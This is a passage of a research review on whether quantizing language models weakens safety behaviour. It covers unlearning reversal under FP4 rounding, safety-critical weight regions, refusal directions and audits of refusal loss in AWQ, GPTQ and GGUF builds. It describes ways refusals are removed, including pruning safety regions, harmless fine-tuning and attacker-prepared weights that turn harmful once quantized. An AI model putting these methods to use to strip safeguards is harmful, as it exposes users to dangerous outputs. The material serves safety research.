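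The clearest evidence comes from machine unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular information, such as copyrighted text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that rounding an unlearned model to 4 bits could bring back text it had supposedly forgotten, while rounding to 8 bits did not. Yuan and Yuan attribute much of this effect to training in bf16, a 16-bit number format. They examined seven public unlearning codebases, including the one from the 2025 experiment, and found that five train entirely in bf16 by default on a single GPU.

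They then trained Llama-2-7B to forget a set of news articles and changed only how the new weights were rounded to bf16. The alternative method, stochastic rounding, rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average result equal the unrounded value. An update one tenth the size of the gap between adjacent bf16 values then has a one-in-ten chance of changing the weight. The table shows how well the model could reproduce the articles word for word. The original model scored 57.0, and a model trained without the articles scored 20.0.

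| Training | Weights changed | Recall score before rounding | Recall score after FP4 rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bf16, ten epochs | 17% | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| Stochastic rounding, ten epochs | 92% | 0.0 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary bf16, stopped early | 17% | 9.1 | 34.0 |
| Stochastic rounding, stopped early | 77% | 10.8 | 12.8 |

The results after ten epochs, or passes through the training data, are hard to interpret on their own. The models scored zero, well below a model never trained on the articles, so training had removed too much, and the model trained with stochastic rounding might have been further from recalling the articles. The runs that stopped early avoid this problem because their scores before FP4 rounding were similar. Rounding to FP4 then raised recall by 24.9 points after ordinary bf16 training, but by only 2.1 after training with stochastic rounding.

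In the ordinary bf16 runs, about 99% of the changed weights were below the 0.0039 cutoff. Stochastic rounding reduced that share to about 19% after ten epochs, close to the 17.5% of all the model's weights that fall below the cutoff. Stochastic rounding also made the update larger, so these runs can't show that location was the only cause.

Yuan and Yuan better isolated the effect of location in a separate experiment. They trained a model with 1 billion weights to forget facts about fictional authors, using 32-bit arithmetic throughout. They let only 9.3% of the weights change, choosing the smallest, the largest or a random selection. After FP4 rounding, the probability of the forgotten answers rose by 26.2 percentage points when training had changed the smallest weights, but fell by 0.9 points for the random selection and 1.5 points for the largest weights. Rounding therefore undid the updates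 to small weights but not those to large ones, the opposite of what the tail hypothesis would predict.

The size of the update also matters. In one series of runs on the smaller model, raising the learning rate by 40% cut the recovery from 26.3 points to 7.4, although 99.7% of the changed weights were still below the cutoff. In Llama-2-7B, restricting 32-bit training to the small weights reproduced only part of the recovery under FP4, and the recall score was 8.0 after rounding.

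The rise in recall also depends heavily on the quantization format. Yuan and Yuan applied GPTQ to one of the models whose training had stopped early. Recall rose by 10.1 points with one scale per channel, but by at most 2.1 with groups of 256 weights or fewer. Only the per-channel version had a typical zero cell wide enough to contain the whole range in which weights could move. This comparison used a single training run. NF4 also raised recall, by 5.3 points, in the ordinary bf16 runs that stopped early.

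Rounding does not always restore removed knowledge, even when the code trains in bf16. In an experiment that removed knowledge useful for cyberattacks from the model Zephyr-7B, accuracy on questions about that knowledge was 34.0% before FP4 rounding and 33.4% after. Far fewer weights froze in this experiment because about 80% of those in the trained layers were small enough to keep changing at the learning rate used.

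Refusal training, like unlearning, suppresses something the earlier model would have done, so erasing the update would bring the old behaviour back. In a small experiment, Yuan and Yuan also trained a Qwen2.5 model on template refusals, and they report the same loss under FP4 after ordinary bf16 training. This shows that the failure can affect refusal training, but it is far from a test of a released chat model. Developers often teach refusal over several stages, and a supervised stage like that of Olmo-3-7B changes nearly all the stored weights, so its update does not fit inside the zero cell.

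The risk is more realistic for a short safety fine-tune run on a single GPU at a low learning rate and then converted to a format with a wide zero cell. Yuan and Yuan recommend recording the share of trained weights that actually change. In their main set of test runs, a 40% threshold correctly classified 62 of 67 models by whether forgotten answers returned after FP4 rounding. If the share is low, they suggest using 32-bit copies of the weights or stochastic rounding, then retuning the learning rate, because the same recipe can train too strongly once the frozen weights start to change.

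## Which weights refusal depends on

A model can need a weight for refusal even if safety fine-tuning never changed it. Suppose a pretrained weight of 0.5 carries a signal that a request is about explosives, and fine-tuning raises a later weight from 0 to 0.1, so that the signal now contributes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 times the input towards refusal. Setting either weight to zero removes this contribution, but comparing the model before and after fine-tuning would show a change only in the second weight.

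Cases like this are probably common, because a model has to understand a request before it can recognise it as harmful, and it learns most of that understanding in pretraining. The evidence that preference training rarely changes the stored values of large weights therefore doesn't settle the fourth link in the tail hypothesis. Settling it requires disturbing weights and measuring how refusals change.

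### Safety-critical regions

The best-known attempt to locate these weights is *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024). They looked for parts of two Llama-2 chat models that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for general ability. These parts made up about 3% of the weights. A separate analysis treated each weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns, called ranks, and the parts made up about 2.5% of those. Removing these parts raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%.

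The damage to general ability may have been larger than it looks. The 7-billion-weight model originally averaged 0.58 on six multiple-choice tests. The 3% figure comes from versions that stayed above 0.5. Random guessing would average about 0.375 on these tests, so a model at 0.5 has lost almost two-fifths of its margin over guessing. The attack success rate also counted any reply, including nonsense, as a success if it lacked a stock refusal phrase.

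When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that scored highest for safety, including those that also mattered for general ability, accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Many of the weights that refusal depends on most are therefore also important for general ability.

A region containing 3% of the weights, about 200 million in the smaller model, is also far too large to be a tail of rare outliers. Even if these were the largest 3% of normally distributed weights, they would start at 2.2 standard deviations from the mean, where a 16-level quantizer still works well.

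A model can also stop refusing while these weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate to 94%. When Wei and colleagues froze the 67% of weights that scored highest for safety, the rate still reached 89%. Unlike rounding, training can learn to bypass frozen weights, but the result shows that keeping the selected weights exact does not guarantee refusal.

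### Why some importance scores favour large weights

Researchers usually can't test billions of weights one at a time, so they rank them with a score. One common score, SNIP, uses the gradient, which is the rate at which a loss *L* changes as a weight *w* changes. For refusal, *L* measures how improbable the model finds a suitable refusal. The score is

|*w* · ∂*L*/∂*w*|

Setting a weight to zero changes it by −*w*, so this product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were deleted. Another score, Wanda, multiplies |*w*| by the size of the weight's inputs to estimate how much deleting the weight would change the layer's output. Both scores favour large weights because they include the weight's size as a factor, which the squared gradient, (∂*L*/∂*w*)², lacks.

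The two kinds of score can rank the same weights in opposite orders:

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Typical input | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Weight × activation | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Squared gradient | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Change in loss from a rounding error of 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

One weight can matter more than another if both are deleted but less if both are rounded. Deletion changes a weight by its full size, while rounding changes it by an error that, in a block with evenly spaced levels, has little to do with the weight's size. The average squared change in the loss from rounding a weight is about (∂*L*/∂*w*)² times the average squared rounding error, so the squared gradient is a better guide to which weights are sensitive to rounding. Absmax scaling leaves the largest weight in each block almost unchanged,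 so rounding may barely affect a weight whose deletion would badly damage the model.

Ranking weights by weight times gradient can favour large weights considerably, even when they are no more sensitive than small ones. For example, if weights and gradients are normally distributed and unrelated, weights beyond three standard deviations make up 0.27% of the total but about 7% of the top 1% by this score. Finding many large weights in a region selected this way is therefore weak evidence that refusal depends on them.

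Excluding weights that also matter for general ability may create the opposite bias. A very large weight tends to score highly on any text, harmful or harmless, so it is likely to be on both lists and be excluded from the safety region. The 3% region might therefore contain either more or fewer large weights than a random sample. Such scores are still in use. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026), for example, combines weight times activation with the same kind of subtraction.

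### A score without the weight's own size

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, object that multiplying by |*w*| assumes that a weight will vary in proportion to its size. Their Expected Safety Impact score is

|σ(*w*) · ∂*S*/∂*w*|

where *S* is the average safety of the model's replies to harmful prompts, as estimated by a second model, and σ is a standard deviation that stands for how much the weight is likely to vary. The paper doesn't specify which group of weights σ describes, but it emphasises differences between modules and layers. If σ is the same for every weight in a matrix, the ranking within that matrix depends only on the gradient.

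In an ordinary block of 64 weights, absmax rounding typically causes an error of about 0.11 standard deviations, whatever the size of the weight. Multiplying a weight's score by 0.11 would therefore give a rough estimate of how much rounding that weight alone affects safety.

Qi and colleagues tested the score by adding random noise to selected weights and measuring attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B with noise added to 1% of the weights.

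| Basis for selecting the weights | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No noise | 15.3% |
| Random selection | 15.6% |
| Gradient alone | 32.4% |
| Weight × activation | 36.8% |
| Weight × gradient | 37.6% |
| Expected Safety Impact | 59.1% |

A reply counted as a success only if it fully complied with the request, so nonsensical replies from a damaged model could not have caused this increase. But the noise test measured only safety, and the noise may also have harmed other abilities.

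Expected Safety Impact, the best score in this test, does not include the weight's own size. It also measures safety through the replies themselves instead of the probability of a chosen text, which may explain most of its advantage. Leaving out size isn't necessarily what helped, since the plain gradient also leaves it out and did slightly worse than the two scores that include it.

In dense models, the highest scores were mainly in the value matrices and feed-forward layers near the middle of the model. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks, the highest scores were mainly in the later experts. Lifar and colleagues found that value matrices had lighter tails than query and key matrices, so the high scores in value matrices are mild evidence against the tail hypothesis. A few outliers within the value or feed-forward matrices could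 still matter.

Training a small share of the weights can also be enough to teach a model to refuse. Training only the top-scoring 1% of an unaligned Llama-3-8B's weights lowered attack success from 41.2% to 5.2% (the paper gives 9.1% in another passage), compared with 4.0% when Qi and colleagues trained every weight. Training a random 1% lowered it only to about 33%. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights of two OLMo models, the models' accuracy fell to chance. The models and tasks differ, but the gradient seems to be a much better guide than size for choosing which weights to train.

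### Different datasets select different weights

If refusal depended on a fixed set of weights, different collections of harmful requests should lead to roughly the same set. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, using several methods to find the set, or region, for each of ten datasets. They divided the number of weights, or other units, in all ten regions by the number in at least one, so identical regions would score 1.

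| Method | What it selects | Overlap | Overlap without general-ability parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight × gradient | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Weight × activation | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Entries of a low-rank update | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

They also tried a method that selects whole layers, but could not reproduce its published results.

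Li and colleagues call the overlap low to moderate, and conclude that a well-defined safety region may not exist or that current methods can't find it reliably. The overlap for single weights is still far above chance, since ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost none in common. But some of it follows from the scores themselves. A weight has the same size whichever dataset is used, so a score that includes size will tend to select the same large weights each time. This may partly explain why scoring by weight times activation gave the most consistent regions, and why their overlap roughly halved after the researchers removed weights that also scored highly on ordinary text.

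Nine of the ten datasets were also samples from the same collection, which limited their variety. In one test of SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, the overlap fell by only 3.3% when the last dataset added was the ninth sample from that collection, but by 23.7% when it was the one dataset from another source. When each dataset covered a single type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, the two weight-level scores selected more similar regions for more similar datasets.

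These results are evidence against the idea that refusal depends on a small, fixed set of outliers that matter little for anything else. If it did, those weights should appear in every region, particularly under scores that favour large weights. The subtraction would remove outliers that support both refusal and general ability, so such outliers could still exist, but they would not easily explain a selective loss of refusals.

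Low overlap doesn't prove that the selected weights are unimportant, because several different sets may each be necessary. For example, if a calculation passes through two layers, removing its weights from either one stops it. Li and colleagues also suggest that other weights may take over when a model can't use the first set, or that the region may have no sharp boundary.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports an even lower overlap, 0.02%, between two sets of weights in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal had similar effects on refusal. However, the method used to select one set chose roughly 2,600 times as many weights as the method used for the other. If the overlap is the number of shared weights divided by the number of weights in either set, as in the paper's other comparisons, it could not exceed about 0.04%.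 An overlap of 0.02% could then mean that half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one.

### How many ordinary weights can produce a refusal

Refusal can depend on something simple in the activations without depending on a few special weights. As Kaya recounts, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a chat model's activations mediates refusal. At each token, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds to their values. A direction is a fixed list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the results gives the projection, which measures how strongly the direction is present. The projection onto the refusal direction tends to be higher for requests that the model refuses.

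Let **r** be the refusal direction, and let a layer add *W***x** to the list, where *W* is a weight matrix and **x** its input. The layer then changes the projection by

**r** · *W***x** = Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

Every weight in the matrix contributes to this sum. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, there are 16.8 million terms.

Suppose each entry of **r** is 1/64 or −1/64, so **r** has length 1, and each input is 1 or −1. If the weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.02, their contributions mostly cancel, and the projection typically changes by about 1.3. Suppose fine-tuning then moves every weight by only 0.0001, half a percent of its typical size, in whichever direction increases the projection for harmful requests. Together, these changes would add 16.8 million × 0.0001/64, or about 26, to the projection, but the histogram of the weights would look almost the same.

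A single outlier of 0.5 would contribute only 0.5/64, or about 0.008. It could contribute much more if its input were very large, which is how super weights affect a model. An input of 1,000 would raise its contribution to about 8. An outlier can therefore affect the refusal direction but isn't necessary for it.

A few strong patterns can control refusal even if no individual weight does, which helps explain how 2.5% of the ranks could matter so much in Llama-2.

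Refusal probably depends on more than one direction. Orgad and colleagues cite later work that found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. They also cite a search for parts of the weight space that affect only safety, which found no clean separation from general ability.

### What a direct test would need

One could test the fourth link directly by adding errors to large and ordinary weights separately and comparing the effects on refusal and general ability. The weights in each matrix could be split into, for example, the largest 0.1%, the next 0.9%, and the rest. Super weights would need their own group, because their effects could hide those of the other weights.

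Each group of weights should receive the same total squared error. If the errors are small and random, and large weights are no more sensitive than others, the errors should do about the same damage in every group on average. If errors in large weights do more damage to refusal but no more to general ability, that supports the fourth link. If they do more damage to both, large weights are important, but not specifically for refusal.

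The total error in the test should be smaller than that of 4-bit rounding. Concentrating the ordinary block's average squared error of 0.0115 in 0.1% of the weights would raise it to 11.5 for those weights, so each would typically move by 3.4 standard deviations, which is as large as many of the weights themselves. With a hundredth of the total error, each large weight would move by about 0.34 standard deviations, while spreading the same total over the remaining 99.9% would move each of those by about 0.011. Running the test at several totals would show whether the result depends on the size of the errors.

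Another control would apply the same per-weight errors to an equal number of randomly chosen weights. Without it, a difference between groups might come from concentrating the error in a few weights rather than from the size of those weights. The test would also need several random selections of weights, harmless prompts to detect excessive refusal, and measures of general ability.

No published experiment appears to have tested how refusal changes when error is added to weights grouped by size. Kaya's comparison of a 4-bit copy with versions whose weight errors have the same total size but a different pattern is a useful template, though it did not group the weights by size. Qi and colleagues added noise to groups of weights, but grouped them by importance score.

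The closest experiment on weight size tested harmful answers rather than refusals. Orgad and colleagues found that removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, about 40,000 to 80,000 in Llama-3.1-8B, greatly reduced harmful answers and mostly preserved other abilities. Removing the same number of other weights from each matrix, chosen at random but with nearly the same distribution of sizes, did not reproduce the effect. Size alone therefore doesn't identify the weights behind harmful answers. Because both sets had similar sizes, the comparison can't show whether large weights matter more than small ones.

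## Measured changes in refusal after quantization

Published audits differ on whether quantized models refuse less often. Some report large drops in refusal, others report almost no change, and a few models refuse more often after quantization.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) reported some of the largest losses in refusal. Kadadekar tested six open models, each with about 1 to 8 billion weights, in GGUF formats from 16 bits per weight down to the 2-bit Q2_K, and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions. This gave 51 builds (one model in one format each).

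In nine builds, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary text held steady or improved. The quality measure, BERTScore, uses a language model to compare a reply with a reference answer. Kadadekar counted quality as steady if it fell by no more than 2 points. In a tenth build, it fell by slightly more than that.

| Model | Format | Change in text quality | Change in refusal |
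|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

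Seven of the nine are AWQ or GPTQ builds, of which the audit included only 11. Two more, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost text quality and refusals together. The drops are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests about 220 harmful prompts per build. With that many prompts, the smallest drops are about two and a half standard errors, and the drops of more than 50 points are too large to be due to chance.

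These figures come from a program that searches replies for refusal phrases. Kadadekar also had a language model, Gemma 3 12B, judge the replies. The next table shows the largest change in refusal, in either direction, that the judge recorded for each format.

| Format | Builds | Largest change in judged refusal, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
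| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 |

By this measure, refusal changed by less than 3 points in every model under Q4_K_M, the popular mixed k-quant. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), the longer report behind the paper, gives larger changes of 3 to 10 points for Q4_K_M on three models where refusal fell by 22 to 62 points under AWQ.

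### Doubts about the AWQ and GPTQ results

The keyword search is unreliable for some of these models. For Mistral-7B, the search missed most of the refusals that the judge recognised, so their refusal rates differed by 64 to 71 points in every GGUF format. Mistral's drops of 12 and 16 points could therefore reflect a change in wording more than in behaviour. In builds that refused less often, the remaining refusals also tended to be longer and to begin in more varied ways, so a search for stock phrases would probably miss more of them.

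Changes in wording can't fully explain the results, since the judge also recorded changes of more than 50 points. Kadadekar then had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of them, and all ten builds in the first table stayed in the same category.

A more serious problem is that the builds ran in different programs. According to Chimeraforge, the GGUF builds, including the 16-bit and 8-bit baselines, ran in Ollama, a program based on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in the Transformers library. The two programs may insert different markers or instructions around a user's message, and a model that learned to refuse in one conversation format may refuse less in another. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 136* warns that such comparisons mix the effect of the program with that of the weight format.

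The results give some reason to suspect this. Rounding Llama-3.2-1B to 4 bits should not improve its text by 8 points, yet AWQ and GPTQ improved it by almost the same amount, even though they produce different rounding errors. Their refusal losses were also within 7 points of each other in all three models for which the table lists both. A shared cause, such as the conversation format, would explain both patterns. The evidence is inconclusive because the two methods also have the same bit width and both use sample text. Running the unquantized models in Transformers would settle the question.

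The three GGUF builds in the first table avoid this problem because their baselines ran in the same program. These builds, all in 2-bit or 3-bit formats, lost 11 to 14 points. This is good evidence of moderate losses at very low precision, but the large 4-bit losses still need to be tested against a better control.

### Rounding error in safety-associated neurons

To look for an internal cause, Kadadekar also used the 16-bit models to select the 5% of neurons in each tested layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. A neuron here is an intermediate value that a layer computes, together with the weights that produce it. In the AWQ and GPTQ builds, these safety-associated neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, a difference far too consistent to be chance.

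This is one of the few measurements relevant to whether quantizers do extra damage to the parts of a model involved in refusal. But the ratio did not predict which builds would lose refusals while keeping their text quality, because it was about the same in those builds as in the others. With only 11 quantized builds, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

Some of the extra error may also come from how Kadadekar selected the neurons. Choosing those with the largest absolute difference in activation favours neurons with large activations, which may also have larger weights. Larger weights increase the rounding step and therefore the absolute error, whether or not a neuron is related to safety.

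The refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests, hardly moved. In every quantized build, its cosine similarity to the original direction stayed above 0.97, where 1 means identical. This includes the builds that had stopped refusing most harmful requests. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) usefully distinguishes a model that no longer recognises danger from one that recognises it but complies anyway, though both can produce the same reply.

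### Why quality scores miss lost refusals

Kadadekar tested whether the usual capability checks could replace a safety test by comparing several measures of text quality with several measures of safety as precision changed. For each of the 36 pairs of measures, the two moved in the same direction in some models and in opposite directions in others.

Kadadekar takes this to mean that the relationship differs between models. But chance alone would produce much the same result. If quality and safety were unrelated, each model would be equally likely to show a positive or a negative correlation, and all six correlations would have the same sign in only about one pairing in 32. The practical advice still holds, because a quality score with no reliable relationship to refusal can't replace a refusal test.

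General tests can miss a loss of refusals because almost all their questions are harmless, and a model can answer those well whether or not it would refuse a harmful one. When Xu and colleagues rounded Mistral-7B's key-value cache, for example, the model refused fewer harmful requests, but its perplexity barely changed.

A multiple-choice safety test can fail to detect a loss of refusal, because a model may still recognize safe answers but give them less often in its own replies. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) included a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal direction deliberately removed. The copy and the original both scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. When they had to write their own replies to difficult prompts, 93.1% of the original's replies were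 safe, compared with 63.3% of the copy's.

Kadadekar proposes a warning sign that takes less work to check, based on how the wording of refusals changes. It flagged all ten builds in the first table and put 23 of the 45 non-baseline builds in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar tuned it on these same builds, so it may work less well on others. It also requires running harmful prompts through the quantized model, so one could count the refusals directly instead.

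### Smaller changes in other audits

According to Prosvirnin and colleagues, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) reported that compression could make a model refuse either less or more, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness.

Kharinaev and colleagues also found that the result depended on both the model and the method. Kaya reports that they audited 66 quantized variants and found no method that was consistently safest. An earlier version of the audit compared four methods on two models. The table shows the share of replies to 1,067 English prompts that a language-model judge rated safe. The judge agreed with human labels 92% of the time.

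| Method | Bits | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 4 | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP# | 4 | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| QuIP# | 2 | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| AQLM | 2 | 89.0% | 77.9% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. AWQ reduced the share of safe replies by only 3.6 and 1.7 points, much less than the losses Kadadekar reports for other models. The QuIP# result for Llama at 4 bits looks odd because it was hardly better than the 2-bit version. That build also lost more than 10 points on SafetyBench, so general damage may explain much of its lower safety score.

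Five linguists labelled replies from some of the Llama builds. They rated 7.4% of the original model's replies unsafe, compared with 7.8% for 4-bit QUIK and 13.5% for 2-bit QuIP#. The share of safe replies from the 2-bit build fell by 11.8 points, but nearly half of that drop came from replies that were gibberish or repeated text, which a score that counts only safe replies would not distinguish from unsafe ones.

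*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that 4-bit rounding is usually harmless. Prasad and Pal tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, with 8-bit GPTQ and with 4-bit AWQ. They ran each version at six sampling temperatures, which control how random the choice of each word is. Six models judged the roughly 322,000 replies. In seven of the nine models tested, 4-bit rounding left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest defences before rounding and whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

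Prasad and Pal also found that the combined harm from rounding and a higher temperature was usually no greater than the sum of their separate effects.

Results at 2 bits are worse. In *Quantization Breaks the Format* (EMNLP 2026, industry track), Park, Kim and Lee wrote the beginning of a compliant answer into the model's turn, so the model only had to continue it. Kaya reports that the failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. Such failures might come from damage to the model's handling of the chat format, without any special damage to the weights behind refusal.

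*QuantiBias* (2026) found a similar threshold in larger models, including a Qwen model with 27 billion weights. It measured how often models rejected stereotypes, which is not the same as refusing dangerous requests. At 4 bits and above, the rejection rate stayed between 1.9 points below and 3.0 points above the original. The rate fell clearly at 2.8 bits and below, and was 30.5 points lower in a 1-bit build.

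### Why the results differ

Model size explains some of the disagreement. In Kadadekar's audit, AWQ and GPTQ lowered the refusal rate of the 1-billion-weight Llama by 62 and 68 points, but that of the 3-billion-weight Llama by only 23 and 21. Small models have fewer weights over which rounding errors can average out. How firmly a model refuses before rounding probably matters too. SmolLM3-3B complied with nearly a fifth of attacks even before rounding, so many of its refusals may have had small decision margins.

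Bits per weight alone do not explain the changes in refusal. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3* lists Q4_K_M at 4.85 bits per weight and AWQ and GPTQ at about 4, so Q4_K_M has an advantage. But Q3_K_S has only 3.5 bits, and its largest change in judged refusal was 8 points, compared with more than 50 for AWQ and GPTQ. Either the format matters a great deal or the difference in programs distorted the comparison. Formats can affect refusal differently even at the same precision. Xu and colleagues found that one common 8-bit floating-point format for the key-value cache turned 30.3% of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals into answers, about 150 times the figure for evenly spaced 8-bit levels.

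AWQ and GPTQ also require sample text for calibration, whereas k-quants can be made without it. FriendliAI's *Deployment safety notice*, a copy of the description that accompanied one of Kadadekar's GPTQ models, lists 128 samples of ordinary web text. Few such samples would contain a harmful request followed by a refusal. This could explain some losses in refusal, but none of these audits varied only the sample text.

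The choice of prompts can also hide a change in refusal. For example, Kadadekar used only English prompts, whereas *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports results for English, Korean and Arabic separately.

Two audits of Llama-3.2-3B reached conflicting results. Kadadekar found large losses of refusal after both AWQ and GPTQ quantization. Kaya tested the same model with jailbreak prompts and found no clear change in compliance after AWQ and slightly less compliance after GPTQ. The audits used different quantization programs, prompts and judges, so the name of the method alone is not enough to predict how a quantized build will behave.

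Even light quantization can change individual answers. Kaya compared three models with their 8-bit copies, giving each the start of a compliant reply. Rounding to 8 bits changed the judge's label on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. The overall rates of harmful replies changed by only about a percentage point, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. At 4 bits, the labels changed on 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0% of prompts.

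A study will miss this cancellation if it counts only the refusals that turned into answers. Xu and colleagues counted this way for the key-value cache, so their figures probably include some ordinary instability, but the largest are far too high for instability to be the whole explanation.

Random sampling adds more variation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts but did not compare quantized copies. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate at which decisions flipped rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Prasad and Pal's own measure of instability reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even where the average attack success rate changed modestly. An audit that takes one reply per prompt can mistake some of this variation for an effect of quantization.

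### Rounding alone and further training

Many quantized models have also gone through extra training, which can weaken refusal far more than rounding does. Wei and colleagues weakened refusal in a Llama-2 model even when they fine-tuned it only on harmless examples. If someone fine-tunes a model, quantizes it and then compares it with the developer's original, they can't tell which step weakened refusal. *Q-resafe* (2025) therefore reports separate results for quantization with and without fine-tuning.

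*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a more direct attempt to separate the causes. The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models using a process that included quantization. Some runs used training text that was new to the model. Others used answers the model had written itself, so they kept the mechanics of fine-tuning but taught the model almost nothing new.

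Training on answers the models had written themselves improved safety at first, but longer training left it slightly worse than in the original models. Training on new text did much more harm. The researchers repeated each run with five random seeds, which matters because such scores are unstable. In these models, then, rounding and the rest of the procedure did little damage by themselves, and most of the lost safety came from the content of the new training data.

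Kadadekar, Kharinaev and colleagues, and Prasad and Pal all studied quantization without deliberate further training, so such training can't explain why their results disagree. They also studied ordinary rounding, whereas Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that an attacker can prepare weights so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantization.

### Comparison with the tail hypothesis

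If lost refusals come from errors in large weights, formats that preserve those weights should preserve refusal. Q4_K_M fits this prediction, since it favours large weights when it sets its step sizes and gives some super weights extra precision. Losses at 2 and 3 bits also fit, but having very few levels makes all weights harder to represent, and almost any explanation would predict more damage at 2 bits than at 5.

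Even taken at face value, the refusal losses under AWQ and GPTQ are explained less well by damage to the largest weights, because both methods usually keep those weights fairly accurate. Kadadekar's GPTQ model used groups of 128, so one outlier could make rounding coarser for the other 127 weights in its group. This could harm refusal by making the ordinary weights less accurate, rather than the large ones.

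AWQ's effect also varied widely between models. It lowered refusal by 62 points in one Llama model, but most of the models that Prasad and Pal tested were no easier to attack after AWQ. Refusal may depend on outlier weights in some models and not in others. This is a guess, because none of these audits measured whether the models that lost refusals had heavier-tailed weight distributions.

QUIK and QuIP# especially complicate the hypothesis because both handle outliers deliberately. QUIK leaves the most important vectors unrounded, and QuIP# rotates the weights before rounding. Kharinaev and colleagues suggest that preserving these important weights may partly explain the differences between methods. Preserving them may have helped in Llama, but QUIK was the worst 4-bit method for Mistral. They describe that Mistral model as unaligned, so its result is also weak evidence about weights that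 safety training changed.

*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that magnitude pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero and leaves the large ones unchanged, quickly weakened refusal in some small models. In Gemma-2-2B, however, deleting 20% of the weights reduced safety by at most 2%. The losses show that keeping every large weight intact is not enough to preserve refusal. They don't show that small weights are specific to refusal, because pruning can also damage a model's general ability.

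Models that refuse more after rounding are the hardest to explain under the hypothesis. Kaya's default 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. Errors in large weights could conceivably either raise or lower refusal. That would account for this result, but the hypothesis would then no longer explain why quantized models should be less safe.

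Refusal also seems less predictable than performance on ordinary text. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that different 3-bit and 4-bit methods tend to make large errors on the same passages. But for refusal, the ranking of AWQ and QUIK reversed when the model changed. The details of each rounding error may therefore matter more than its size. Researchers can test this by giving a model other weight errors of the same size.

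## What in the rounding error changes refusal

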